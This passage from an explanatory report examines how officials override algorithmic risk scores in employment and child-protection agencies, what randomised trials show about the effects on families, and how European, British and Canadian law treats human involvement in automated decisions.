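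The committee rule produced no exceptions, so it also blocked any that would have been justified. It may also have diverted jobseekers to other services. A caseworker who thought a jobseeker needed coaching had to get the committee's approval, but could assign intensive support or refer the person to a local office without asking anyone. Some of the 10,953 moves into intensive support may have begun that way, though the data can't show how many. Since April 2023, caseworkers have been free to override in any direction, and the screen lists the inputs that mattered most to the prediction. The model changed at the same time, which makes it hard to compare the two periods.

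The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases. In a 2024 decision by the data protection regulator, the ICO, the department says the tool recommends which immigration action staff could consider next, to save them time searching for records. Officials reportedly have to explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Privacy International (2025), a campaign group, complained to the regulator that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review. The complaint does not show how often officials accept recommendations they would reject if both choices took equal effort.

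Requiring a written reason makes an official stop and think, and gives a supervisor something to check. The reasons can also help improve the tool. In Sweden, they showed that the tool was recommending a programme to people who already had jobs lined up, which a few extra questions before the recommendation could have prevented. Free text captures reasons missing from the list, but someone has to read thousands of entries.

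Because officials have to explain only their overrides, a tired official can save time by agreeing, and there is no record of why anyone accepted a bad recommendation. Requiring a reason for every decision would remove the imbalance, but at Swedish override rates it would multiply the paperwork by about seven, and most entries would probably say "agree with tool". An agency could instead require reasons for every override and a random tenth of agreements. On Rambjer's sample, that would mean about 29,000 explanations instead of 131,000. Officials would have to learn that an agreement needs explaining only after they had made the decision, or agreeing would still look easier.

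**A limited number of overrides.** Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, work out how an official should spend a fixed allowance. In their model, the default gives a scarce place to the neediest household, and an override gives it to another household that would gain more. The official should override when the extra gain is at least

T = V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Here τ is the number of periods left (including the current one), k is the number of overrides left, and V is the total benefit the official can expect from then on. The threshold T is the value of saving an override for later.

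Suppose a caseworker has one override and two weeks left. In half of all weeks the default is already best, in a quarter an override would add 2 units of benefit, and in a quarter it would add 10. An override saved for the last week is worth 3 units on average, so in the first of the two weeks the caseworker should spend it on a gain of 10 but not on a gain of 2. With three weeks left, saving it is worth 4.75 units. A gain of 4 would therefore justify an override with two weeks left but not with three.

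Doubling the gain from every override also doubles the threshold, so the caseworker would override just as often. The spread of the gains matters more. If a few cases offer much larger gains than the rest, such as a housing place that averts a crisis, the caseworker should save overrides for them. Waiting brings little when the gains are all similar, so the caseworker should then use the overrides early.

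Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where staff choose between emergency shelter and scarcer transitional housing. The researchers inferred the default rule from past assignments. The limit on overrides is an assumption of the model, since nobody in St. Louis had set a quota. Staff overrode the default in favour of a service more often when people had recently left it and freed places. Overrides were also most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. This fits the idea that staff use up a limited number of overrides early, but staffing and intake schedules could explain it equally well.

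A real quota would limit the harm that officials with poor judgement can do, and might make officials save their overrides for the cases that matter most. The average Swedish caseworker in the study made about 147 decisions and 20 overrides, so a limit of ten would have halved that caseworker's overrides. But many recorded overrides were for people who did not qualify for a programme, and counting these towards the quota would leave fewer for cases that call for judgement. Two people in the same position could also get different decisions because one came in March and the other in December, after the overrides had run out.

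A quota on overrides is most harmful when the tool malfunctions. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that Allegheny County's screeners departed from the tool more often when a computing fault had made the displayed score wrong. Under a quota, they would have run short of overrides during the fault, unless the county had exempted corrections of factual errors.

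## What happens to the people concerned

To learn whether a score helps the people it describes, researchers need similar cases in which officials did not see a score. A few studies, most of them in child protection, have made that comparison in working agencies. Their results range from fewer injured children to hardly any effect.

### Families with and without a score

From November 2020 to March 2022, software in the larger Colorado county randomly selected the families whose scores a screening team could see. Grimon and Mills followed the 4,681 children in this trial, who appeared on 2,832 reports. The routine was nearly the same for both groups. Someone entered the report's number in the tool, and the team either saw the scores or wrote "No Score". When scores were available, teams wrote them down at least 73% of the time.

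The trial randomly assigned mothers to groups, and children stayed in their mother's group if someone reported them again. This matters because the average child had 2.2 reports during the trial. If each report had been assigned separately, few children with several reports would have gone through the whole trial without a team seeing their score. For a child with three reports, the chance of a team seeing it at least once would have been 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%.

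Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records. They counted six kinds of visit linked to maltreatment: urgent admissions, injuries, emergency visits that better care might have prevented, substance use or exposure, assault or self-harm, and diagnosed maltreatment. They started counting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. To combine the counts into a harm index, they subtracted the control group's average from each count, divided by its standard deviation, and averaged the six results.

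Dividing each measure by its standard deviation gives rare events a lot of influence. Suppose the standard deviation were 1.5 for urgent admissions and 0.1 for diagnosed maltreatment. One more admission would add 0.67 to its part of the index, while one more diagnosis would add 10.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index | 0 | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
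| Urgent admissions per child | 0.543 | −0.069 (13%) | 0.112 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (21%) | 0.068 |
| Substance-related visits per child | 0.079 | −0.034 (44%) | 0.063 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 percentage points (60%) | 0.004 |

Children who went into foster care during the trial were 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than the rest. The average improvement of 0.05 was about a ninth of that gap, but it includes families whose score the team never looked at. Dividing it by 0.73 gives an effect of about 0.07 where teams did look. The tool was temporarily down for 11% of the children assigned to have a score, and their results resembled the control group's, as expected if the score caused the improvement.

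Injuries fell by an estimated 21%, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. The clearest change was among the few children with the most hospital visits, but Grimon and Mills had not registered that comparison in advance. New reports fell by 5%, which could easily be chance, and the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about removals from home.

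The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. Grimon and Mills estimate that it saved the public at least $1.25 million, counting $62,500 for each of 20 children kept out of the worst 1%. This assumes that maltreatment was prevented in every one of these cases, which hospital records cannot establish.

### How 29% became 21%

In the January 2025 version of Grimon and Mills's paper, injuries fell by 29% among the 3,431 children whose first report came in the trial's first year. The February 2026 version uses all 4,681 children.

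There was a good reason to leave out the children who entered the trial later. The hospital records end in June 2022, so a child who entered in late March had only about two months in which a visit could count. When the trial ended, teams could also see scores for families in the control group. Both problems make the two groups' results more alike and hide part of any real effect. But the researchers had not planned to leave these children out, and a choice made after a trial can favour one result even if nobody intends it to. Leaving them out moved the result for injuries across the usual 5% significance threshold.

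The researchers had not planned how to combine the outcomes. The first version's index had five kinds of visit, and the second added substance use and exposure. Other ways of combining them gave broadly similar results. The weakest was for a plain count of visits, which fell by 13% (p = 0.100). The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans, lists many more outcomes, including broken bones, asthma visits and truancy, some of them at intervals from one month to three years. With so many outcomes, a few would look significant by chance. All six parts of the index fell, which is reassuring, but they are not independent because one visit can count under several headings.

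The software that assigned families also overwrote the assignments of 238 children, whom the researchers dropped. After a later correction, it assigned siblings with no recorded mother separately, then showed their scores if any one of them was assigned to the tool. Three such siblings therefore had a one-in-eight chance of being in the control group instead of one in two. Grimon and Mills knew how this error worked, so they could adjust for it by comparing these children only with others from sibling groups of the same size.

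The January 2025 version of the paper reported strong evidence (p < 0.001) that the tool had narrowed at least one of the gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender or income. Grimon and Mills later traced that result to an error in how their statistical software handled repeated variable names. The estimated gaps are still 50 to 80% smaller with the tool, but none of the reductions is statistically significant.

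### What the teams did differently

Teams that saw the score did not investigate more often, nor did they investigate more of the high-scoring children, but they apparently chose better among children with similar scores. Investigators found an injury on 6% of the children they visited when the team had not seen the score, and on 11% when it had. Investigators did not normally know the score themselves, so the higher rate is probably due to visiting different children rather than looking harder.

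Finding an injured child helps only if the investigation leads to some protection. In *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, Lacey, Rittenhouse and Simon test whether investigations protect children in Allegheny County, where scores above a cutoff led to an investigation by default. Children just above the cutoff had fewer injuries and more preventive care in the next two months than those just below it. This makes it more plausible that better-chosen investigations reduced harm in Colorado.

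The notes from the Colorado meetings, in which teams with the score mentioned time, siblings and custody more often, give some idea of how the choices improved. According to the January 2025 version, Grimon and Mills grouped the words according to their theory of how the tool might work, after a search for telltale phrases and an automatic sorting of the notes into topics both found nothing. A newer topic model, trained on notes from about 11,000 reports, did detect a small difference. Given one set of notes written with the tool and one without, it would correctly tell them apart about 55% of the time, slightly better than chance.

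The list of time words is also broad. It includes "new" and "now", which suggest attention to the latest report, but also "past", "prior" and "hx" (history). Some of the increase may therefore come from discussion of the same history that the score summarises. Siblings' circumstances and custody are better examples of facts the score leaves out, but the evidence that teams mentioned them more is weaker (p = 0.059).

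Nearly all the benefit came in difficult cases. About half the children had notes with signs of doubt, such as "unclear" or a question mark. Harm fell by about 0.1 standard deviations for these children and not at all for the others. The benefit was also concentrated in cases that teams discussed for 15 minutes or more. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could put more effort into the hard part of the decision. But difficult cases also involved more harm to begin with, so there was more to prevent.

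It is unclear whether the number itself mattered. Both groups opened the tool, so opening it cannot explain the difference, but seeing any score might have reminded a team to think about the family's history. A trial that gave some teams a short written history and others a score could separate the effect of the number from the effect of the reminder.

Investigation rates changed most for Black children with below-median scores. Without the tool, teams investigated them 60 percentage points more often than other low-scoring children, but with it the rates were similar. The trial included only 170 Black children, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23, so a single child could change that group's rate by four percentage points. The size of the change is therefore unreliable, though its direction was the same in several checks.

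### If the score had decided

By law, the county could not let the tool decide alone. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. They ranked the children in the control group by score and supposed that the algorithm would investigate the top 30%, the same share as the teams. Each child then fell into one of four groups:

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would close |
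|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | Use the harm on record | Assume that closing the case would have done no extra harm |
| **Team closed** | Subtract an assumed benefit | Use the harm on record |

For a child whose case the team closed but the algorithm would have investigated, the estimated harm is

max(y − R, H)

Here y is the child's actual harm, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and H is the lowest possible value of the index. A child with none of the six kinds of visit scores H and cannot improve on it. If y is 0.8 and R is 0.5, the estimate is 0.3.

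The assumption in the top right of the table favours the algorithm, because it supposes that the algorithm can close cases without harming the child. Even under this assumption, teams with the score had slightly better results than the algorithm as long as an investigation lowered harm by less than one standard deviation. Above that, the two did about equally well. A benefit of more than one standard deviation is unlikely, since even the gap between children in foster care and the rest was only about half a standard deviation.

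The difference between the teams and the algorithm is well within the margin of error, so the exercise does not prove that the teams were better. It also provides no evidence that giving teams the score and then removing their discretion would have helped. It does suggest that some groups would have been worse off, because following the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams investigated without the score.

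A milder rule would leave most decisions to the team but require an investigation for every score of 20. Without the tool, children with that score whose cases the team closed went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, the figure was about 0.1, though the difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.070). Teams that could see the score apparently already caught most of the children the rule is meant to catch. According to an estimate in the January 2025 version, the rule would have increased the number of investigations in the county by about a fifth.

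These results concern one fairly simple model that did not include the new allegation. Grimon and Mills also tested a hypothetical rule that used perfect foresight to select the 30% of children who would suffer most for investigation. It outperformed the teams if each investigation reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation. No real tool could match that rule, but one with richer data might come closer than this model did.

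### More placements in Northampton County

In a second randomised trial, decisions responded more directly to the score. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*). When supervisors had a score alongside the usual case records, more of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services. Little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

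The Northampton supervisors acted on high scores, whereas the Colorado teams made better choices without investigating high-scoring children more often. The benefit to children is harder to judge in Northampton. Fewer reports may mean less maltreatment, but a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might have reported, so some of the fall in reports could come from the placements themselves. Unnecessary placements seriously harm families.

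More placements can also distort later checks of a tool. If a model predicts placement and officials respond to high scores by placing more children, the model will look more accurate even if it has become no better at detecting danger.

### Mornings, afternoons and fading effects

In the third county, a technical limitation, instead of a random draw, determined which teams could see the score. After the tool launched on 16 December 2021, teams that met in the morning could display the score, but teams that met in the afternoon could not. Haim and Vaithianathan used 129,479 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child on one report.

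The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in afternoon decisions after the launch from the change in morning decisions. If the morning rate of investigation fell from 45% to 43% while the afternoon rate rose from 40% to 41%, the estimated effect would be −2 − 1 = −3 percentage points. This removes any lasting difference between the sessions, which could be large here. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average score was 11 in both.

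The method is weakest for the period before the launch, because Haim and Vaithianathan had no precise record of which reports went to which session. They tried to correct for this by adjusting for the supervisor and the date, but without a reliable earlier gap to subtract, it is hard to know how much of the later gap came from the tool.

Overall, the tool slightly lowered the rate of screening in, but the estimate was mostly indistinguishable from zero. The paper gives conflicting accounts of low-risk reports. According to the abstract, access to the score made teams less likely to screen them in. The results section first attributes the overall effect to *higher* rates for low and very low risk, then uses a statistical model to report lower rates for low and medium risk. The conflict may arise partly because the first comparison uses raw averages and the second adjusts for other differences.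 Until someone resolves the conflict, the finding that the tool spared low-risk families an investigation deserves little weight.

Haim and Vaithianathan also found that teams with the tool were more likely to give the low-risk cases they screened in an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. That would matter to parents even if the number of visits stayed the same, because a formal finding usually puts the person responsible on a state register, which can bar them from certain jobs.

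The paper's figures on later outcomes are weak evidence of whether children were better off. Removals within 75 days were more common when teams had consulted the score (0.36% against 0.13%), but that is a difference between about 16 and 10 records. One table shows more new reports within two years when teams used the tool, and another, with a larger sample, shows fewer. Supervisors also chose when to consult the score, and may have chosen to for the more worrying families.

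The tool's measured effect on decisions faded after the first months, possibly because staff learned from it. Staff choose which meetings to attend, so the same person may sit in a morning team one week and an afternoon team the next. Someone who learned from the morning scores to spot certain risks would make better decisions in the afternoon too, shrinking the gap between the sessions even though the tool was still helping.

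In the Colorado trial, the reduction in harm was about the same across the first three quarters of the children, in order of entry. The last quarter showed no reduction, but those children had the least time to appear in hospital records. There was therefore no clear sign that the effect faded over the seventeen months.

### Why the results differ

The Douglas County trial is the least informative about children. Grimon and Mills report that Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022) found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates. The pandemic disrupted the trial, and because it was randomized by team and day, a family that was reported again could switch groups.

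| Place | What officials were deciding | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Colorado county | Whether to investigate | Random by household | Less harm, same rate of investigation |
| Northampton County | Which cases need closer scrutiny | Random access to the score | More placements and services at highest risk, fewer later reports |
| Third county | Whether and how to investigate | Morning against afternoon | Small changes that faded |
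| Douglas County | Whether to investigate | Random by team and day | Slightly shorter discussions |
| Fribourg, Switzerland | What help to give jobseekers | Random half of cases | More early meetings for people with good prospects |

The stage of the decision probably explains part of this. When a report first arrives, the allegation and the law settle many cases, so the score matters less. Later, officials have more choices about services and placement. But tools at later stages do not always help. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) used data on more than a million maltreatment investigations. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, tools that staff used after screening had no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments. The tools narrowed racial gaps but may have led to more intervention in low-income families.

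Staff in both Colorado counties and the third county could ignore the score, so its effect depended on whether they found it worth consulting. In the larger Colorado county, staff had helped design the tool and knew what it left out. In Fribourg, caseworkers largely ignored forecasts that were worse than their own guesses, which was reasonable. The display also differed between agencies, but none of these trials varied it, so its effect is unknown.

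The tools' developers took part in several of the studies. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which built the larger Colorado county's tool, also supplied the scores and random assignments for the trial there. Grimon and Mills work at other universities, and their main outcomes came from hospitals, which gives some protection against bias. Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, co-wrote *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), which found narrower racial gaps in Allegheny. She also co-wrote the morning-and-afternoon study, which found some of the smallest effects, so her involvement has not guaranteed a flattering result. A trial run entirely by outsiders would still be more convincing.

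The choice of which outcome to measure may matter most. Grimon and Mills found almost no effect on investigations, new reports or removals, and might have concluded that the tool was useless if they had not also looked at hospital records, where the benefit appeared. The other child protection studies did not report hospital records, so children in the third county, where the measured effects were small, may or may not have been better off.

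For jobseekers, the corresponding outcomes are work and earnings. Rambjer measured both in Sweden. Every caseworker there had the tool, so the results show the effects of overriding the score but not whether jobseekers would have been better off without one.

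## What law and office rules require of the human decision

European data protection law gives people extra rights when decisions about them are automated. Whether these rights apply can depend on what an official does between the score and the decision. The agency will want to show that its staff really decide, which a jobseeker who feels wronged may want to dispute.

### When a score counts as the decision

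Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. A law that authorises such decisions must safeguard the person, at least by giving them the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the result.

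An official's signature on every decision may not be enough to show that none was made "solely" by a machine. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives banks scores predicting whether people will pay their debts. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

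The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, a customer could not use the right to an explanation of automated decisions against SCHUFA, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the score counted as a decision because of this finding of fact. The same score might not have counted as a decision at a bank that treated it as one consideration among several.

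### A caseworker who nearly always agrees

The ruling sets no percentage above which a caseworker follows a score too often, and agreement alone would be a poor test. Consider two invented caseworkers whose decisions each match the tool's recommendation in 97 of 100 cases:

| | Would have agreed without the tool | Would have disagreed | Gave way to the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker A | 80 | 20 | 17 |
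| Caseworker B | 95 | 5 | 2 |

Caseworker A followed the tool in 85% of the disputed cases, and caseworker B in 40%. A court would have good grounds to find that A draws strongly on the tool, but much weaker grounds to find the same of B. An agency can tell the two apart only if it records what each caseworker thought before seeing the recommendation. The Douglas County routine would produce this record if teams wrote down their first assessment.

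The German finding also covered only people with poor scores. Caseworkers may be free to override a tool's recommendation in one direction but not the other. Swedish caseworkers regularly overrode their tool, but under the committee rule, none in Rambjer's data gave job search assistance when the tool recommended against it. The recommendation effectively decided who was denied that service. A court would still have to ask whether missing out on the assistance significantly affects a jobseeker, and whether Swedish law authorised the arrangement.

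### Austria's jobseeker score

Austrian courts have applied the SCHUFA test to a tool much like Sweden's. From 2016 the public employment service, the AMS, developed a model called AMAS that predicted a jobseeker's chance of being in work for a certain number of days within a set period. Its inputs included age group, gender, nationality group, education, health, care duties and work history. The model sorted jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low prospects. The medium group was to get the most support, and the low group could not get the most expensive training. Caseworkers would make the final decision.

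The AMS planned to make the tool compulsory in January 2021. Five years of litigation followed:

| Date | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Data protection authority | Banned the tool from January 2021 unless it had a proper legal basis |
| December 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban because caseworkers made the final decision |
| December 2023 | Supreme Administrative Court | Overturned that judgment and sent the case back |
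| September 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Lifted the ban again |

In *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) found that the law governing the AMS was clear enough to let it use personal data to assess a jobseeker's prospects. But that law contained no provision allowing a score to decide which group a jobseeker belonged to, so the tool lacked a legal basis if the score was decisive.

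The caseworkers' final say did not settle the case in the AMS's favour, since the bank had the final say in the SCHUFA case too. Training caseworkers not to accept the score without question was not enough either. The training might show that other factors also influenced the grouping, but the score could still be decisive. The lower court had not established what else caseworkers would take into account, or how much weight they would give it.

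The ruling extends the SCHUFA reasoning to an agency that both calculates and uses the score. The fit is slightly awkward, because the CJEU was concerned about a gap in legal protection that arose between two organisations, and a jobseeker would have had only the AMS to ask. The extension makes sense if the aim is to stop an agency from avoiding Article 22 by having an official sign off on the score.

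When the case came back, the Federal Administrative Court looked more closely at the caseworker's role. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade press report, quotes its conclusion that the involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". Several features persuaded the court:

- A personal interview always came before the assessment.
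- Caseworkers could correct the score, and had to when their own assessment differed. The software could not then overwrite the correction.
- They could see an explanation of the grouping and ask a designated colleague to check it.
- Offices tracked corrections, so that managers could intervene if someone accepted the scores routinely.

Most of these facts concern instructions and software. The data protection authority had argued that short appointments would push caseworkers into routinely accepting the score. The court saw no sign that they would, but the AMS had never made the tool compulsory, so the court had no record of compulsory everyday use to examine. Tracking corrections would have helped, though the figures would not have distinguished caseworker A from caseworker B.

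Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), an entry in an EU agency's database, reports that the court left open only an extraordinary appeal. It also describes the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use, but the tool no longer existed. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the AMS had to delete its data and development work in autumn 2020 and lost almost all of the about €2.5 million it had invested. The head of the AMS said it would not revive the project.

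### Britain and Canada

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. A supervisor who approves forty recommendations in ten minutes spends an average of 15 seconds on each, which would be hard to call meaningful involvement. The Act doesn't set a minimum, but ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful.

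These provisions have applied since February 2026 and also loosened the older rule. A significant decision without meaningful human involvement is now generally lawful if the organisation tells the person about it and lets them comment, get a human to intervene and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. SCHUFA came after Britain left the EU, so British courts may consider it but need not follow it.

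Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, also covers systems that only assist an official, so it mostly avoids arguments about whether a decision was "solely" automated. A federal department must assess a system's likely impact on a scale from I to IV and publish the result. At levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard to reverse, a human must make the final decision. But the directive binds only federal bodies, and child protection is mainly a provincial matter.

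### What the EU AI Act will require

The GDPR rule asks whether a human really decided. The EU's AI Act asks whether the human was in a position to supervise the tool. Its Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits and services. (A checklist whose points people set by hand may fall outside the Act's definition of AI altogether.)

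Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company or body that supplies a system, the provider, must deliver it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular case
- stop the system

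All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that the provider is the right party to hold the duty to make awareness of automation bias possible, because workload, motivation and office organisation also cause the bias, and the agency using the tool controls those. The agency has a separate duty to choose competent overseers. An enforcer would also struggle to prove that bias had occurred, because for many decisions nobody knows what the unbiased answer would have been.

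Awareness may not achieve much either. In Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment, warnings about a tool's limits left people's decisions unchanged. A provider could satisfy the Act's wording with a similar warning and barely change what caseworkers do. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's forthcoming technical standards to refer to current research on how people use such tools, and raise the possibility of regulating the risk of automation bias itself.

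Agencies have time to prepare, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties shortly before they were due to apply. The position in December 2026 is:

| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies |
| AI Act, duty to support staff's understanding of AI | Applies since February 2025, but weaker since July 2026 |
| AI Act, human oversight of high-risk systems in areas such as public benefits | From 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
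| The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| UK test of meaningful human involvement | Applies |
| Canadian directive | Applies |

Because of the last date for older systems, an agency that starts using a tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could run it for more than two and a half years before the oversight duties apply. The duty to support staff's understanding covers such a tool now, but the 2026 amendment makes clear that employers need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

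### Can people do what the rules ask?

Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen on defendants and loans, thinks rules of this kind rest on a mistaken assumption. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The policies rely on officials to judge how good a tool is, notice its errors and depart from it at the right moments. Green argues that the research shows people generally can't do this reliably.

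If he is right, the rules may be harmful as well as ineffective. A promise that a human will check every case makes it easier for an agency to adopt a poor tool. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker who did not choose the tool, can't change it and may have had ten minutes for the case. The managers who bought the tool and the company that built it are better able to prevent errors, but they can avoid blame by pointing to the caseworker's power to override it.

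The evidence about errors is more mixed than this suggests. Allegheny County's screeners often corrected for scores that were too low, probably because they had other evidence. Green's argument is most convincing where officials have only the information the tool uses or have no time to look further.

A human decision also has benefits that accuracy figures don't measure. A jobseeker can tell a caseworker that the register has missed her new job, and a parent can explain that the old reports concern somebody else. This right to be heard would be worth having even if caseworkers were no better than the tool on average. Green's proposal is compatible with that right, since he objects to relying on the official as the safeguard that makes a tool acceptable.

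He would require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review that case and approve or reject it. This is stricter than the approach of the Austrian court, which accepted training, instructions and monitoring without a measurement of their effects.

Such a test could be fairly simple. Suppose an agency takes 200 old cases whose proper handling a panel has agreed, and plants a factual error, such as another family's history, in the scores for 40 of them. Similar groups of staff decide the cases with and without the score:

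| | Right without the score | Right with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 160 cases with a sound score | 112 | 128 |
| 40 cases with a planted error | 30 | 22 |
| All 200 | 142 | 150 |

In this invented result, the tool helps overall, but the oversight does not work as promised. Compared with working alone, staff make 10 more correct decisions per 100 cases when the scores are sound, but 20 fewer when they are faulty. The tool would therefore stop improving decisions overall if more than a third of its scores were faulty, so the agency could monitor that share after launch.

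Staff who know they are taking part in a test may be more careful than usual, and a panel's agreed answer can be wrong. Still, the test would reveal an oversight arrangement that fails badly, and it makes the agency responsible for that failure before any caseworker uses the tool to make a real decision.

### When selection is the burden

Even perfect oversight of the final decision may come too late if a model has already helped choose whose case is reviewed. In November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, go through Targeted Case Review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the department as saying that a member of staff will always decide the selected cases.

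That assurance protects claimants from a machine wrongly cutting their payments, but not from the review itself, which can mean finding documents, answering personal questions and worrying about the rent. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that only 21% of reviews identify payment errors. At that rate, 100,000 reviews would put 79,000 people through the process without finding an error, even if every final decision were correct.

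Selecting claims better could reduce the number of people reviewed without an error. If the model raised the share of reviews that find an error to 30%, the department could find the same 21,000 errors with 70,000 reviews, and that number would fall to 49,000. The department also says that these reviews have already saved £1.7 billion, but that figure covers the whole review programme, so it doesn't measure what the new model adds.

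The model could also shift the burden of reviews onto particular groups. The Administrative Fairness Lab says that earlier tools at the department disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad. Suppose two groups make errors equally often, but the model selects one of them twice as often without being any better at detecting its errors. People in that group will face twice as many needless reviews on average, and caseworkers can't undo that by closing the reviews correctly. They are also unlikely to notice the disparity, because they see only the claims the model selected and not the similar ones it passed over.

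British law may treat selection for review as a separate decision, depending on whether a review affects someone as significantly as a legal effect would and how much choice staff have over whom to review. The department says some of the model's criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. The concern about fraud is reasonable, but the secrecy makes it hard for a claimant to argue that the selection was unfair. The department could itself protect claimants better by also reviewing a random sample of claims. It could then compare the model's success rate with that of random selection and check whether any group gets more reviews than its error rate warrants.

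### Software that shapes the reasons

The US Social Security Administration requires examiners to use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) when they first decide whether someone qualifies for disability benefits. eCAT would pass most tests of human involvement, since an examiner answers every question and makes every finding. In *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, Talbert (2026) argues that it can still constrain the decision.

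The regulations set out five steps, from whether the claimant is working to whether they could do some other job. eCAT takes the examiner through them in screens with required fields. It fixes the options at each stage and the order in which the examiner considers evidence, then produces a standard explanation from the answers. Appeal judges later rely on that explanation. If the software has no place for a legally valid line of reasoning, the explanation will not contain it, and a judge can't tell whether the examiner rejected the argument or never had the chance to make it.

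Talbert's example is a software update that stopped examiners from using the agency's rule 204.00 to settle a claim, although the agency had not amended the regulation. But the update's stated purpose was to prevent *inadvertent* use of the rule, so it may only have stopped a common mistake. Talbert does not show how many claims came out differently. A fixed sequence also makes an examiner less likely to skip a step or leave a finding unexplained.

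US Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment tool for immigration detention could make. Release was still a lawful outcome, and officials still made the decisions, but Talbert cites an estimate that the change halved releases.

American agencies must usually publish a binding rule in draft and invite comments before adopting it. Talbert, a data scientist writing in a personal capacity, would apply this requirement to changes in software if officials have to use the software, it limits which lawful lines of reasoning they can follow across cases, and it feeds the record courts examine. Small changes to screens or cutoffs would be exempt unless they noticeably altered the results. That exemption needs care with allocation scores, because moving a cutoff can change overnight who gets help, even when the caseworker's questions stay the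 same, as happened in Sweden in September 2022.
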